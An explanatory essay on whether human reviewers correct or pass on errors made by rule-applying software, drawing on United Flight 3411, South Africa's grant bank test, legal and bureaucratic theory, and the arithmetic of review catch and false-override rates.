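# Rule-following automation and human review: when staff check the machine and when they pass on its errors

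## The question and its terms

Many organisations use software to apply rules to people's cases, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, which defendants count as high risk and which passenger loses a seat on a full aircraft. Often an employee sees the output before it affects anyone, and the organisation expects that employee to notice errors. Researchers, auditors and courts have examined whether this arrangement works, and their findings differ. Some reviewers correct the machine's errors, others pass them on, and some add their own.

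### United Express Flight 3411

On 9 April 2017, United Airlines Flight 3411, operated by Republic Airways on a 70-seat regional jet, was due to leave Chicago's O'Hare airport for Louisville, Kentucky, at 5.40 pm. *United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411* (Klint, 2017) reproduces the airline's account of what followed. An earlier flight to Louisville had a mechanical fault, and four crew members due to travel on it had to work a flight out of Louisville the next morning. Without them, United expected to cancel at least one flight and disrupt more than 100 customers' journeys. It moved them to Flight 3411, which was full, so four passengers already seated would have to give up their places. An agent offered $800 in travel credit, plus meals and a hotel, but nobody accepted. The agent then got four names from the selection process for "involuntary denied boarding", the industry's term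 for refusing a seat to someone with a valid ticket.

Two of the four, a couple, left when a supervisor spoke to them. The other two were David Dao, a 69-year-old physician, and his wife. Dao refused to go because he had patients to see the next day. The supervisor consulted a zone controller, who indicated that the next step was to call the authorities. The supervisor then went back and warned Dao of this. One passenger offered to leave for $1,000, but United needed two volunteers to let the Daos stay, and nobody else would go without a guarantee of reaching Louisville that night. Security officers from the Chicago Department of Aviation boarded the aircraft. While the supervisor was outside trying to phone a manager, the officers pulled Dao from his seat and dragged him down the aisle. His lawyer said he lost two front teeth, broke his nose and suffered a concussion (Fortune, 2017).

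Accounts differ on how the four passengers were chosen. Passengers told NBC News that the airline had picked people at random with an algorithm, but NBC Connecticut noted that industry insiders and the airline's contract with its customers pointed to a procedure with little randomness. United's later review of the incident describes a ranking. The process is automatic and gate agents do not decide who goes, according to the summary in Fox Business' *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping*. Passengers without a seat assignment are bumped first, followed by those who paid the lowest fares. Check-in time sets the order among people who paid the same. Customers with status in the frequent-flyer programme, a rank above ordinary membership, keep their seats unless everyone aboard has status, in which case those with the lowest status go first. Unaccompanied minors and passengers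 with disabilities are exempt.

Fortune reported that United's letter to a Senate committee gave the deciding factors as fare class and domestic itineraries, a slightly different list. InsideHook quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that agents used a computer program to pick fliers "of the least value" to the airline. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Age of the Algorithm* concludes that the program "likely" placed Dao among the least valuable customers aboard, but gives no record of his rank.

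Some observers suspected racial discrimination. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) examined United's priority rules, the booking records of every ticketed passenger and statements from staff. It found that the airline had set non-discriminatory criteria and applied them properly. It also found two breaches of the rules on compensation and written notice, but took no enforcement action. The public record therefore favours a fixed ranking over a lottery, but the department's letter does not give the ranking, and the record does not show why these four people ranked lowest. The four were two couples, which also fits a ranking, since two people on one booking usually share a fare and a check-in time.

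United's view of its staff's conduct changed within three weeks. The day after the incident, its chief executive, Oscar Munoz, wrote a letter praising employees because they had "followed established procedures" (Fortune, 2017). The airline's review, published on 27 April, listed four failures, including "insufficient employee training and empowerment" (quoted in Axios, *United admits failures aboard Flight 3411 to Louisville*, 2017). In his *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee* (2017), Munoz called this the most important of the four and said employees had lacked "the authority to do what was right". On 4 May, United's president, Scott Kirby, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that staff could not offer enough money or enough alternative routes, and that the company had let its rules "stand in the way of common sense" (*Questions, Answers, and Perspectives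 on the Current State of Airline Travel*, 2018).

United Airlines (2017) announced ten changes with the review, several of which replaced one rule with another. Seated passengers would no longer have to give up their seats unless safety or security was at risk, and travelling crew would need a booking at least an hour before departure. Other changes gave employees more discretion. They could now offer passengers up to $10,000 to give up a seat, and a new team would suggest alternatives, such as using a nearby airport or going by car. United also planned to add an automated check-in system that would ask passengers in advance what they would accept to fly later.

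The review is United's own account, published between a public scandal and two congressional hearings, on the day the airline settled with Dao. A company in that position may prefer to blame its policies, and Klint reads some of the phrasing as quietly shifting blame towards Chicago's security officers. On the question of authority, though, people inside the airline gave much the same account as the review. InsideHook cites Wall Street Journal sources who said employees could lose their jobs for straying from the rules. The Conversation's *Is there something wrong with the culture at United Airlines?* also reports that workers quickly learned the risk of challenging a rule, and quotes a former executive who told the Journal that Munoz had probably not known "how rule-based the employees are". Both articles rely on the Journal's reporting, so they are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations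 would be. A commenter on the website Technology and Society offers the plausible conjecture that software that logs every seat, ticket and decision exposes an agent who bends a rule for a good reason, where a supervisor might once have ignored it.

### A rule and the people who apply it

The case contains two problems, and either could have occurred without the other. The first is that the rule left out relevant facts. The ranking exempted children travelling alone and disabled passengers, but it did not account for a doctor's appointments the next morning or the chance that the delayed flight would still leave that evening. That flight did leave, several hours late, and Klint notes that one of the displaced passengers travelled on it. A better rule could have prevented the confrontation without anyone exercising judgement. For example, an airline that raises its offer until enough people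 accept does not need to rank its passengers.

The other problem lies with the people who acted on the result. Even with the same ranking, a supervisor with more authority could have accepted the $1,000 volunteer and kept bidding for a second, or found the crew another way to Louisville. Nobody on the scene appears to have had that authority, or to have reached anyone who did in time. Witnesses contradicted one another on whether United offered to let one of the Daos stay aboard, and the U.S. Department of Transportation could not determine whether it had.

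The case is only partly about obedience to procedure. Chicago's aviation commissioner, Ginger Evans, testified at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the security officers had broken their own department's operating procedure, which allowed force only when absolutely necessary. The airline employees followed their rules up to and including the call for force, but the officers broke theirs in using it, so freedom to depart from a rule can also do harm.

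### Terms

*Rule-following automation* is any system that turns data about a case into a decision or recommendation by a fixed procedure. The simplest systems apply written eligibility rules, such as an income limit for a benefit. United's ranking belongs with these, as does Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. Other systems use a learned score, which a statistical program computes for each new case using weights fitted to past ones. A cut-off then turns the score into an action. The recidivism scores that 99% Invisible discusses draw on a person's arrests, convictions and answers to a questionnaire, and some judges consult them on bail and sentencing. The newest systems are AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that take several steps by themselves, such as reading a claim, looking up the policy and sending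 the refusal. They count here when an organisation uses them to apply its policy to cases. Nobody wrote out their procedure line by line, and they may treat two similar cases differently, but the organisation has still chosen in advance the model and instructions that handle every case.

*Judgement* is deciding whether a rule's result makes sense in a particular case, using facts and purposes that the rule leaves out. It differs from the authority to act on that decision. A gate agent may see that a result is absurd but have no permitted way to change it.

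A *reviewer* is an employee who can accept, change or reject the machine's output before it takes effect. The supervisor on Flight 3411 hardly met this definition. Her role came between the list and the passengers, as a reviewer's would, but by United's own account she had little power to change the result. Organisations can describe such an employee as a safeguard, so it matters what she is actually allowed to do.

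An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the machine's output. Two rates separate right overrides from wrong ones. The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false-override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes. Suppose a system gets 100 cases wrong and 900 right. A reviewer who corrects 40 of the wrong outputs and changes 18 of the correct ones has a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false-override rate of 2 per cent.

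"Wrong" has two senses. A system may misread its data or misapply its rule, or it may apply the rule exactly and reach a result that defeats the rule's purpose or does harm out of proportion to that purpose. Flight 3411 is an example of the second sense, since the federal investigation found that United had used its criteria properly. A reviewer who checked only that the machine had followed its procedure would have approved the list.

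*Deference* is accepting the machine's output because the machine produced it, without an independent assessment. A reviewer who looks into a case and concludes that the machine is right has not deferred, although the file will show the same acceptance. An employee who thinks the output is wrong but carries it out for fear of being fired has not deferred either. Insiders' accounts of United are more consistent with fear than with trust in the computer.

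Commentators on the incident offered other explanations. Hon (2017), in *We need to talk about algorithms*, argued that deciding is tiring, so people hand decisions over to rules and then blame the rules, though people made them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, interviewed by 99% Invisible, holds that people trust results that look scientific, and that such results also give them a way out of difficult decisions. Neither had evidence about what the staff at O'Hare were thinking. The distinction still matters in practice, because training in a system's weaknesses may help an employee who trusts it too much but will do little for one who expects to lose her job.

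*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information, including one's own observations. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a benefits officer overlooks an obvious underpayment because no warning appeared. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong output, as when the same officer sends out a demand for a debt that the payslips on her desk disprove. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. Both may occur in the same organisation, with some employees approving everything and others ignoring the system.

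Designers of these arrangements also use three terms for the human's position. A person is *in the loop* when no output takes effect until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* when outputs take effect automatically while the person watches and can step in. A person is *over the loop* when they set the system's goals and limits and examine its results in bulk, without seeing each case. None of these terms implies that the person has the time, information or authority to change anything.

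### Check or relay

A reviewer is a *check* if review leaves fewer or less harmful errors than the machine alone would, and a *relay* if the machine's errors pass through unchanged. The comparison is with the machine alone because even a reviewer who misses most errors may be better than none. Review can also make results worse, when wrong overrides outnumber right ones or do more damage. Whether review helps or hurts depends on the catch rate, the false-override rate and how often the machine errs.

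The same employee can check for one kind of error and relay another. A clerk may reliably spot a misspelt name but never question the formula that produced the debt. On Flight 3411, the airline's staff relayed a bad list, and the officers who followed them broke a passenger's nose, an injury the ranking alone could not have caused.

### Why the evidence may conflict

Researchers can tell whether a reviewer checked the machine or passed on its errors only if they know which outputs were wrong and what the reviewer did with them. Few sources report both. In theoretical work, researchers can identify the conditions under which review would help, but not how often workplaces meet them. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the errors and can count how many people catch them, but the participants are often volunteers with nothing at stake, and the machine may fail far more often than a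 system in daily use. Experiments with professionals involve people with real expertise, but usually still use cases where nobody's liberty or income depends on the answer.

Records of deployed systems cover decisions with real consequences, but they often lack the right answer. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Public inquiries can compel documents and testimony, but governments mostly set them up after something has gone badly wrong. Flight 3411 also became known because something went wrong and passengers filmed it. If an agent had quietly persuaded a second volunteer to leave, there would have been no footage and no hearings. Review logs show how many seconds a reviewer spent on a case, but not what she was thinking. Staff can explain why they went along with the machine, but they speak with hindsight and sometimes in their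 own defence. Legal texts set out what review should involve. Trials of remedies test whether a particular change helps in one setting.

Some of the disagreement will therefore come from real differences between workplaces in how good the machine is, whether reviewers have information it lacks, and what happens to employees who disagree with it. Some will come from what researchers choose to measure. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and its reviewers accept everything, a study of agreement will find total deference, while a study of accuracy in the same office will find that staff were right 95 per cent of the time.

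## Theory: how a rule applied without judgement causes harm

According to the federal investigation, United applied its ranking properly on Flight 3411, and the result was still bad. Legal philosophy has an explanation for such cases that does not depend on computers. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) summarises the account he gave at length in his book *Playing by the Rules*.

### Why every rule misfires

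Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose, which he calls its *background justification*. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it also excludes a well-behaved guide dog that would not annoy them. It is *under-inclusive* because it does not exclude a customer's bear or pig. A minimum driving age of sixteen has both faults, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not. Careful drafting can reduce the misfit, but even when a rule seems to fit its purpose perfectly, a situation may arise that nobody imagined when writing it.

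The misfit between a rule and its purpose does little harm if the person applying the rule may set it aside to serve the purpose. Schauer calls this *particularistic* decision-making, in which the rule is only a rule of thumb. A rule in the full sense is *entrenched*, meaning that the decision-maker treats it as a reason to act even where it gives the wrong result. Having such a rule therefore means accepting some wrong results, which can occur even when everybody follows it correctly. Schauer's rule-sensitive particularism lies between these positions. Under it, an official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among those merits. A reviewer who may override a computer's output for a good reason also works somewhere between the two positions.

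Software can entrench a rule more firmly than a "no dogs" sign on a restaurant door. A waiter can see a guide dog's harness and make an exception, but a program receives only the facts its designers provided for. In Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, the computer scientist Josh Kroll argues that a mechanised rule has little capacity to detect or correct mistakes. Designers usually respond by making the rule more complex. That may reduce the number of errors, Kroll writes, but those that remain are less intuitive and harder for the people affected to challenge.

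The main alternative to a rule is a *standard*, which states an aim and leaves the details to whoever decides the case. A limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule in advance, whereas officials and judges work out the content of a standard afterwards, one case at a time. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know beforehand what the law requires. The balance depends largely on how often similar cases arise, because a rule written once saves work in each of them.

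Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A speed limit is a rule, but it could vary with the weather, traffic and type of vehicle, while an official applying a standard might look at only one fact. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity, which lawmakers can change. His analysis favours a rule for a benefit with millions of applicants, but it does not support a rule that is cheap to apply and measures the wrong thing.

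### South Africa's bank test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had no means of support during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million people, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Since April 2022 every applicant has had to pass a monthly bank test.

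The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the South African Social Security Agency decides whether to award a grant. A person applies online and answers questions about money. The agency checks the name against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and then checks the applicant's bank account. If the month's deposits exceed R624, the agency refuses the grant. If the bank check and the database checks give different results, the agency uses the bank result.

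The bank test counts every deposit as income, whatever it was for. An opinion article in Daily Maverick gives the example of an unemployed person whose aunt dies. Relatives send funeral money to that person's account, the family spends it on the burial, and the agency refuses the grant because of the deposit. The same can happen with a loan, or with money received for a relative who has no account. The article's two writers are not neutral, because they work for the legal centre that represented a friend of the court in the case, but the judgment describes the test in the same way.

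In Schauer's terms, the rule is over-inclusive because it excludes people who are still destitute after the deposit. It is also under-inclusive because someone who earned R2,000 in cash and never banked it would pass. Both errors come from treating a figure in a record as the fact it is supposed to represent. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake when it averaged annual income.

The National Treasury defended the test, arguing that a benefit on this scale needs protection against fraud and error, that no other method could prove income as reliably, and that appeals could correct mistaken refusals. It also warned that excluding irregular payments from the definition of income would be very expensive, with an upper estimate of R60 billion a year. The budget for 2024/25 was R33.6 billion. Twala accepted the need for safeguards but found the cost estimates highly speculative. He ruled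 that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money to which a person has a legal right. He also declared both the bank test and the database checks unconstitutional.

The appeals that Treasury relied on could not have corrected the fault. They went to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred applicants from submitting anything they had not supplied with the original application. A person refused because of funeral money could ask for a new decision but could not submit the undertaker's invoice. The government conceded in court that this form of appeal was too narrow. A reviewer who has only the machine's information will usually repeat its mistake, even if she is willing to disagree with it.

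The judge also found that the state had kept using the bank test to cut the number of recipients. The grant's history offers some support for this. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that the Department of Social Development had R44 billion to reach 10.5 million people and said it had introduced the test to stay within that amount. Only 5.2 million people qualified at first. If the finding is right, some of the wrong refusals helped the state stay within its budget but defeated the purpose of the grant, and an official who corrected them would have been working against her employer's aim.

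That finding remains under challenge. Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The department later told Parliament that it could not finalise a successor policy until it had the ruling, allAfrica reported. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the hearing, the organisations that brought the case put the rate of wrongful exclusion through the databases at 33 per cent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 per cent. Both figures come from one side of the case. If anything like a third of the database results are wrong, it is hard to believe that the rejection rate is so high only because most appeals were hopeless.

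### Officials and machines that follow the letter

Officials produced results like these long before computers did. The sociologist Robert Merton described the process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An organisation needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules and rewards them for doing so. Over time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and, in Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The discipline that makes the organisation efficient in ordinary cases therefore causes failures in cases that the rule-makers did not foresee.

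His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Balchen applied for United States citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone there with an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag.

Merton explained such officials' behaviour partly by their career incentives, rather than simply by timidity or stupidity. Their jobs offered steady salaries, pensions and promotion by seniority. Officials could lose all of these by breaking a rule, but could improve few of them by bending one wisely. Colleagues also shared an interest in defending established procedure against outsiders. Merton offered this as theory, with illustrations, and called for studies to test it. The reports that United employees feared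 for their jobs fit his point about careers better than his point about changed values, since someone who obeys out of fear may still know what the rule was for.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. If the machine also acts too fast for anyone to interfere, its makers need to be sure they have specified what they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Human supervision is weak protection in such cases, because people may not understand what is going wrong until the damage is done.

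In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener illustrated literal obedience with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. They did not state the conditions they took for granted, such as their son's survival. The South African regulations similarly set an income limit without saying that money held for someone else is not income.

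The book also considers why people hand decisions to machines. They do so partly for speed and accuracy, but Wiener suspected that they also want to escape responsibility for decisions that might end badly. They can shift that responsibility to chance, to superiors, or to a device that seems objective and that they do not fully understand. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case.

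### Where the discretion goes

Automation also changes who exercises judgement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described this change in Dutch public agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and have room to decide how a rule applies to them. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer guides or limits what they can do. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides routine cases, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands had moved in this direction.

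Someone still has to choose what counts as income or which database prevails when records conflict, but now makes that choice once, for everyone. Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, including less arbitrary treatment. But they worried that designers who translate a law into code make choices about its meaning that legislators and courts rarely examine. The argument applies best to agencies that process large numbers of similar cases, and less well to teachers or police officers on patrol.

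*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines software that helps a Dutch city decide whether residents qualify for welfare. A contractor built the system, called Avola, which puts the written law into a rule engine, and legal experts validate the result. Caseworkers consult it before making the final decision, so it belongs at the screen level. The researchers worked with eight people from the city administration, ombudsman offices and civil society groups to identify possible hazards, including wrongful denial of benefits and residents' inability to contest it. They did not count actual failures or interview the system's developers, whose choices matter most on Bovens and Zouridis's account.

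### Random errors and repeated errors

Centralised choices also change how errors spread. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and officers decide their cases individually, making mistakes at random in 2 per cent of them. As a result, 2,000 people receive a wrong decision. If they all appeal and a different officer with the same error rate reviews each case independently, about 40 decisions remain wrong.

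Now suppose that a program wrongly refuses the claims of 2,000 people who receive money on behalf of relatives, and decides all other claims correctly. Its error rate is also 2 per cent, but it refuses the same 2,000 people every time they apply. An appeal that reruns the rule on the same data produces the same refusal.

The two systems also distribute the harm differently. If the agency decides afresh each month, both cause 24,000 wrong refusals a year. Random errors are spread across all claimants, so a typical claimant loses a month's payment about once in four years. Under the faulty rule, the same 2,000 people lose all twelve payments and everyone else loses none. The accuracy rate is the same in both cases, so it does not show this difference.

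The figure of 40 is a best case. Real officers share training, guidance and prejudices, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The figure also holds only if wronged people are the only ones who appeal. A new officer who decided all 100,000 cases again would wrongly decide some of the 98,000 that her colleagues had got right.

South Africa had a much larger repeated failure in the grant's first months. The agency rejected 3.3 million applications, 2.1 million of them because the applicant's name appeared in the unemployment insurance database. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that the agency later said up to 85 per cent of those 2.1 million rejections, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

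Repeated errors have the advantage that a single correction can fix them all, whereas random errors have to be found one file at a time. According to Brookings, an automated system can also keep a complete record of the facts, the rule and the outcome, which nobody can do for a human decision. The benefit depends on somebody examining the record and having the power to change the rule.

### The case for mechanical rules

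A large body of research suggests that replacing rules with judgement would often make decisions worse. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction of behaviour, in which an expert weighs the information in her head, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it by a fixed procedure. He found about twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as success in training or reoffending on parole. In nearly all of them, the mechanical method did as well as the experts or better.

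William Grove, David Zald and colleagues tested that conclusion on 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was on average about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgement. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two were about equal in the rest. The experts' experience made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which casts doubt on the belief that meeting the person improves the decision.

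Inconsistency is one reason for the experts' poor showing. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), use that word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. At one insurance company, they asked underwriters to price identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. Noise adds to error in the same way as *bias*, which is the average error in one direction:

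mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If officials have a bias of 3 units and a noise of 4, their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A fixed rule with a bias of 4 and no noise has a mean squared error of 16, so it is better on this measure despite its larger bias. But mean squared error does not depend on whether the same people bear the mistakes each time, so it does not measure the unfairness in the scale example.

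Rules also restrain officials who are prejudiced or incompetent. DeCew (1994), in her review of *Playing By the Rules*, explains that Schauer defends rules chiefly as a way to allocate power and guard against bad decision-makers. An organisation should make its officials follow a rule if it fears their mistakes more than those the rule will produce. Schauer does not rest his case on fairness, because treating everyone alike can mean ignoring differences that matter. In Brookings' account, a banker who had the discretion to lend to a good applicant below the formal threshold often used it for existing or well-connected customers. Credit scores made decisions easier to check, but they disadvantaged people who did not resemble the bank's previous borrowers.

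This evidence is good reason to distrust unaided judgement, but it covers only formulas whose predictions researchers could compare with what later happened. Many administrative rules have never been tested this way. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to allocate scarce Covid-19 vaccines. The formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of catching the disease, so senior staff working from home came ahead of doctors on the wards. According to Brookings, the first group included only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents, or junior doctors. After someone raised the problem, a review added two more. Research on tested formulas doesn't support using Stanford's formula, or a deposit limit that counts funeral money as income.

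### The broken leg

Meehl himself allowed an exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and habits. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula on learning that the professor had just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare. Such cases are the best argument for having a human reviewer, who may know a decisive fact that the machine's rule omits.

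Meehl thought that people would claim exceptions like the broken leg far more often than they found real ones. In his example, a doctor can confirm the fracture, and almost nobody who has just broken a leg goes to the cinema that evening. The special facts that experts cite are usually harder to verify, and their effect on the outcome is less certain. A parole officer may sense that a prisoner has changed, but she cannot confirm it, and the effect of such a change on reoffending is unclear.

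People easily underestimate how strong the evidence for overriding a formula must be. If a yes-or-no formula is right nine times in ten and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override helps only when a new fact makes the formula more likely wrong than right. To do that, the fact must be more than nine times as common among the cases the formula gets wrong as among those it gets right. Few impressions from an interview are likely to be that informative. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and lose more accuracy than they gain. Researchers have since looked for the same problem among judges and managers.

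The funeral deposit is closer to a real broken leg than most of these examples. A death certificate and an undertaker's invoice can show what the money was for, and once an official accepts them, the money is clearly not the applicant's income. Treasury would still have reason to worry about fraud, because some applicants would forge these papers and checking them for millions of people would cost money. An agency could limit the cost by reviewing only disputed refusals and listing the documents it will accept. This would be another rule, and it would fit some cases badly, but it would take account of what the money was for, which the bank balance does not show.

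## Theory: the arithmetic of a second check

If South Africa's grant agency let its officials consider the undertaker's invoice, they would reverse some wrong refusals but also some right ones. Review would leave the agency with fewer errors only if officials reversed more wrong refusals than right ones, which would depend partly on how often the machine was wrong.

### When review reduces errors

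Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-override rate. She misses a share 1 − c of the machine's errors, which leaves e(1 − c). She also changes a share f of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)f:

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The machine alone makes errors at the rate e. Review improves on that only if the errors the reviewer removes, ec, outnumber the ones she adds, (1 − e)f. Dividing both by e gives the break-even condition:

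c > f(1 − e)/e

In an invented example, a machine gets 5 per cent of 10,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct outputs. The machine alone makes 500 errors. The reviewer adds 190 by changing correct outputs, however many of the machine's errors she catches. If she catches 80 per cent of the machine's errors, 100 of them remain, and the total is 290. If she catches 20 per cent, 400 remain, and the total is 590, which is worse than having no reviewer. She must catch 190 of the 500, or 38 per cent, to offset the errors she adds. Experimenters have measured real rates by planting errors.

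A better machine makes the condition harder to meet. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the machine makes 100 errors and the same reviewer spoils 198 of its 9,900 correct outputs. Even if she caught every machine error, the total would rise from 100 errors to 198. With f at 2 per cent, no catch rate is high enough once the machine's error rate drops below about 1.96 per cent. If an organisation improves its software and its reviewers work as they did before, a check that used to reduce errors can start to increase them.

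The formula also leaves out the time the review takes. At five minutes a case, the reviewer with the 80 per cent catch rate needs 833 hours to check the 10,000 cases. She reduces the total number of errors by 210, which works out at about four hours of work per error.

### Counting harm instead of errors

Errors are rarely all equally bad. A wrong refusal in South Africa leaves a destitute person without that month's grant, while a wrong override costs the state the same sum. Many people would consider the refusal far worse. If a missed machine error does *w* times as much damage as a wrong override, the condition becomes:

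c > f(1 − e)/(we)

With w at 10 and the machine's error rate at 1 per cent, the break-even catch rate is 19.8 per cent, and review can again reduce total harm. If a wrong override counts as one unit of harm, the machine's 100 errors do 1,000 units without review. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them leaves 20, worth 200 units, and adds 198 units through her own wrong overrides, for a total of 398. A reviewer who catches 20 per cent reduces the total only to 998.

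The weights can also mean that review does more harm than good. Suppose the machine's errors are mostly small overpayments, while a wrong override stops the income of someone who qualifies. If the override is ten times as harmful, the break-even catch rate at a 5 per cent error rate is 380 per cent, which no reviewer can reach. An experiment can't settle the value of w, because it depends on how much people mind each kind of mistake. South Africa's Treasury and the lawyers for the grant's applicants would probably choose very different values, so they could disagree about review even if they agreed on every measured rate.

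### The reviewer's threshold

A reviewer usually can't raise her catch rate without also raising her false-override rate. She overrides an output when her doubts about it pass some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, separates this threshold (the *criterion*) from *sensitivity*, which is how well her evidence distinguishes errors from correct outputs.

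Suppose a reviewer could catch 84 per cent of wrong outputs, but would wrongly override 16 per cent of right ones, if half of all outputs were wrong. By demanding stronger evidence before she overrides, she can cut her false-override rate to 2 per cent, but her catch rate then drops to 48 per cent. The 48 per cent figure rests on the theory's usual assumption that the strength of her evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones.

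If the machine errs in only 1 per cent of cases, the reviewer minimises total errors by overriding about 15 outputs in 10,000, ten of them rightly and five wrongly. That leaves 95 errors instead of 100. She catches only 10 per cent of the machine's errors, and an auditor might conclude that she approves everything without reading it. If missed errors were ten times as harmful as wrong overrides, her best threshold would catch 44 per cent of errors and wrongly override 1.6 per cent of correct outputs. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence of deference unless one also knows how often the machine is wrong and how much its errors matter.

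### Why reviewers miss errors

Some errors are invisible to the reviewer because she has the same faulty data as the machine. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors in the first example come from wrong income records that also appear on her screen. Even if she catches 80 per cent of the other 200, her overall catch rate is 32 per cent, below the 38 per cent she needs.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a more general version of this problem. In cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, an alarm alerts an operator, who then decides whether something is really wrong. They treated the operator and the alarm as one detection system with two noisy channels whose noise is partly correlated. The more the two tend to err on the same cases, the less the second one adds. Engineers usually choose the setting that best balances detections and false alarms for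 the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best results for the pair, which also depend on how the operator monitors and on her workload.

A hypothetical agency shows how workload can have this effect. It has 10,000 decided claims, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer with time to examine 200 files. A sensitive alarm flags 80 of the wrong decisions and 990 sound ones. The reviewer can read fewer than a fifth of the flagged files, and if she picks them at random she finds about 15 errors. A stricter alarm flags only 60 wrong decisions and 99 sound ones, but she has time to read all 159 files. The stricter alarm misses more errors, but it gives the reviewer four times as many to correct.

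The catch rate can also fall when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have studied it mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the effect too.

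Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Such a shift increases misses and usually reduces false alarms. In an office, the catch rate and the false-override rate would therefore both fall. That could reduce total errors if the reviewer had been overriding too readily, but it would be dangerous where missed errors cause most of the harm. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

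It is also unclear how well the finding applies to paperwork. The shift was larger in studies that told people after each trial whether they had been right, and a caseworker who approves a refusal may never learn whether it was correct. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks in which people without feedback shifted the opposite way, counting more borderline items as targets when real targets became rare. A reviewer who rarely sees a real error might likewise start changing outputs that are unusual but correct.

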